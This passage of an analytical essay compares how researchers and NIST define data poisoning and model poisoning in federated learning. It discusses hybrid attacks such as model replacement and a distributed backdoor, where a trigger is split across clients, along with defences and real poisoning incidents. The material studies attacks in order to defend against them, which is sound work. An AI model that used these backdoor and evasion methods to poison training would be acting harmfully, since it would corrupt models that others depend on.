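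Researchers studying data poisoning have since produced proofs of their own, but these protect individual predictions, whereas the proof for Krum concerns the direction of training. Vassilev and colleagues describe defences that divide the training data into separate parts and train a model on each. Suppose 100 such models vote on a picture, 60 for "dog" and 40 for "cat". An added example can change only the model trained on its part, so if nine poisoned examples are added, "dog" still wins by at least 51 to 49. These defences require the defender to hold the training data, which a federated server doesn't.

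### Attacks that fit under both headings

In model replacement, the attacker trains on poisoned data and then scales up the update, so the attack tampers with both the data and the update. The *distributed backdoor attack* of Xie and colleagues does too. If the trigger is a square, for example, each of four malicious clients stamps a different quarter of it on some images and relabels them. Once the model is trained, the attacker uses the whole square. Sagar and colleagues report that the whole trigger succeeds more often than any of its parts, even though it never appears in the training data.

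*SoK* calls the attack a hybrid because the clients also scale up their updates. Splitting the trigger requires only access to the clients' data, so without the scaling the attack would be pure data poisoning, although it would make no sense outside distributed training.

Sagar and colleagues list distributed backdoors as data poisoning and model replacement as model poisoning, even though both combine poisoned data with scaling. They also list edge-case backdoors, which use unusual inputs, as data poisoning. *Attack of the Tails*, the original study of edge-case backdoors, tested both data-poisoning and model-poisoning versions, so neither label fits all of them.

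*SoK*, a major benchmark, avoids this problem by making hybrids a third category, but it reports their results together with data poisoning because the goals are similar. Most of the attacks in its data poisoning results therefore need control of the software. They include model replacement and the attack in which Bhagoji and colleagues alternated between a malicious objective and a stealth objective. Both come from studies that helped establish model poisoning in federated learning.

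A hybrid category is useful for choosing defences, because clipping deals with the scaling but not with the poisoned data. It is less useful for describing an attacker's access, because scaling an update requires control of the client's software, so every hybrid counts as model poisoning by that measure.

### Four sets of definitions

*Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, by Kairouz, McMahan and colleagues, is the earliest of the four works in this table.

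| Work | Data poisoning | Model poisoning | Relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kairouz and colleagues | Changing a client's training data | Changing the update that a client sends | Data poisoning is a special case |
| Sagar and colleagues | Altering the data of at least one client | Directly manipulating the update | Data poisoning is a subset |
| *SoK* | Manipulating training data | Manipulating local training or its result | Separate, with hybrids in between |
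| Vassilev and colleagues | Controlling part of the training data | Controlling the model's parameters | Separate |

Sagar and colleagues call data poisoning a subset of model poisoning because it eventually leads to model poisoning. A stronger argument is that a model poisoner can imitate any data poisoner. By their reasoning, a broken sensor would also count as model poisoning, because it changes the update indirectly. Their categories also conflict with the subset claim, since they describe Byzantine attacks under data poisoning. Their example is a client that sends a "randomly generated model trained over modified training data", but a model can't be both randomly generated and the product of training.

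NIST bases its definitions on what the attacker controls. Vassilev and colleagues list control of training data, of the model and of source code as separate capabilities. Sending a malicious update counts as controlling the model, so they class boosting and model replacement as model poisoning. A client that changes the training program and sends whatever the program computes is harder to classify. Their glossary definition of model poisoning includes modifying the training process, which suggests that this client is a model poisoner, but changing the program also requires control of source code.

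NIST's taxonomy defines "model poisoning" more broadly than most work on federated learning does, because it includes suppliers who distribute poisoned models. Suppose a group of hospitals downloads a language model with a hidden backdoor and fine-tunes it together. NIST's definition counts this as model poisoning even if every hospital is honest. Robust aggregation would not remove the backdoor, since it was in the model before the first update.

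"Data poisoning" has a narrower meaning in the index of Vassilev and colleagues' NIST taxonomy than in its glossary. For models that make predictions, the index lists data poisoning only among attacks on availability and gives backdoor and targeted poisoning their own entries. Elsewhere, the taxonomy treats both as forms of data poisoning. NIST has since identified an error on the page where the index begins, so the entries may change.

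### The case for separation

The best argument for studying the attacks separately is that different people can carry them out. Vassilev and colleagues describe three real poisoning incidents, none of which involved federated learning or required control of the training software:

- Twitter users corrupted Microsoft's chatbot Tay in 2016, and Microsoft took it down after less than a day.
- Attackers sent millions of emails to mislead Gmail's spam filter.
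- Someone submitted altered samples of a ransomware family through a virus-sharing platform, and the VirusTotal service then misclassified that family.

In each case, the system learned from material that outsiders could submit. The incidents are evidence that people will poison data when it is easy, but we can infer little from them about whether anyone would take over thousands of phones to alter updates.

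The defences also differ. For data poisoning, Vassilev and colleagues recommend measures such as removing suspicious examples and training several models that vote. For model poisoning, they list Byzantine-resilient aggregation, clipping and differential privacy, but warn that the last two usually reduce accuracy without giving complete protection. An operator deciding whether to pay for data inspections or secure hardware needs to know which attack is more likely, and a single "poisoning" category would not show this.

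Studying data poisoning and model poisoning separately helps show who could attack a system, what resources they would need and which part of a client needs protection. Researchers also need to separate the attacks to measure how much an attacker gains from controlling software, because that measurement requires holding everything else fixed, including the attacker's goal and the number of clients.

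### The case for joint treatment

A server usually can't determine how a client produced its update, so its aggregation rule has to defend against both attacks. The failures Blanchard and colleagues considered already included biased data as well as stalled machines. Their guarantee holds for any vectors the Byzantine workers send, including those computed from false labels. But it assumes that honest workers draw their data from the same distribution, so it doesn't cover an honest hospital with unusual patients.

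The guarantee also covers only one attacker goal. An aggregate that points roughly in the direction of the true gradient can still contain a small, persistent component that teaches the model a backdoor. Even a proof that covers every means of attack can therefore miss backdoors, which are now the goal of most data poisoners in federated learning.

Treating the two attacks together also makes proofs more useful. The strongest results prove what is impossible against the weaker attacker and what a defence achieves against the stronger one, so each result covers both attacks. Farhadkhani and colleagues did this in 2024.

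Researchers on the Byzantine side produced much of the theory that connects the two attacks. Guerraoui and El Mhamdi both co-wrote the 2017 paper. Guerraoui also co-wrote the equivalence theorem, and El Mhamdi co-wrote the study that turned malicious gradients into poisoned images. *Byzantine Machine Learning* (2026), a recent analysis of Multi-Krum, cites that study.

Some defences also carry over between the fields. An early method for cleaning spam data adds each example to the training set and rejects it if accuracy falls. The accuracy check that Bhagoji and colleagues had to evade applies the same test to a client's update.

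Researchers have been slower to combine the two attacks in experiments. *SoK* argues that evaluating them separately has fragmented the field, and its comparison of seven earlier works lists none as testing both. This overstates the problem, because the comparison lists a 2022 paper by Shejwalkar and colleagues as testing only data poisoning. That paper appears to be the published version of *Back to the Drawing Board*, which compared both attacks. *SoK* also keeps part of the old division by scoring model poisoning on accuracy alone and data poisoning mainly on attack success rate. To compare how well a server is protected against the two attacks, researchers would have to test each attack with both goals and, for each goal, measure both attacks the same way.
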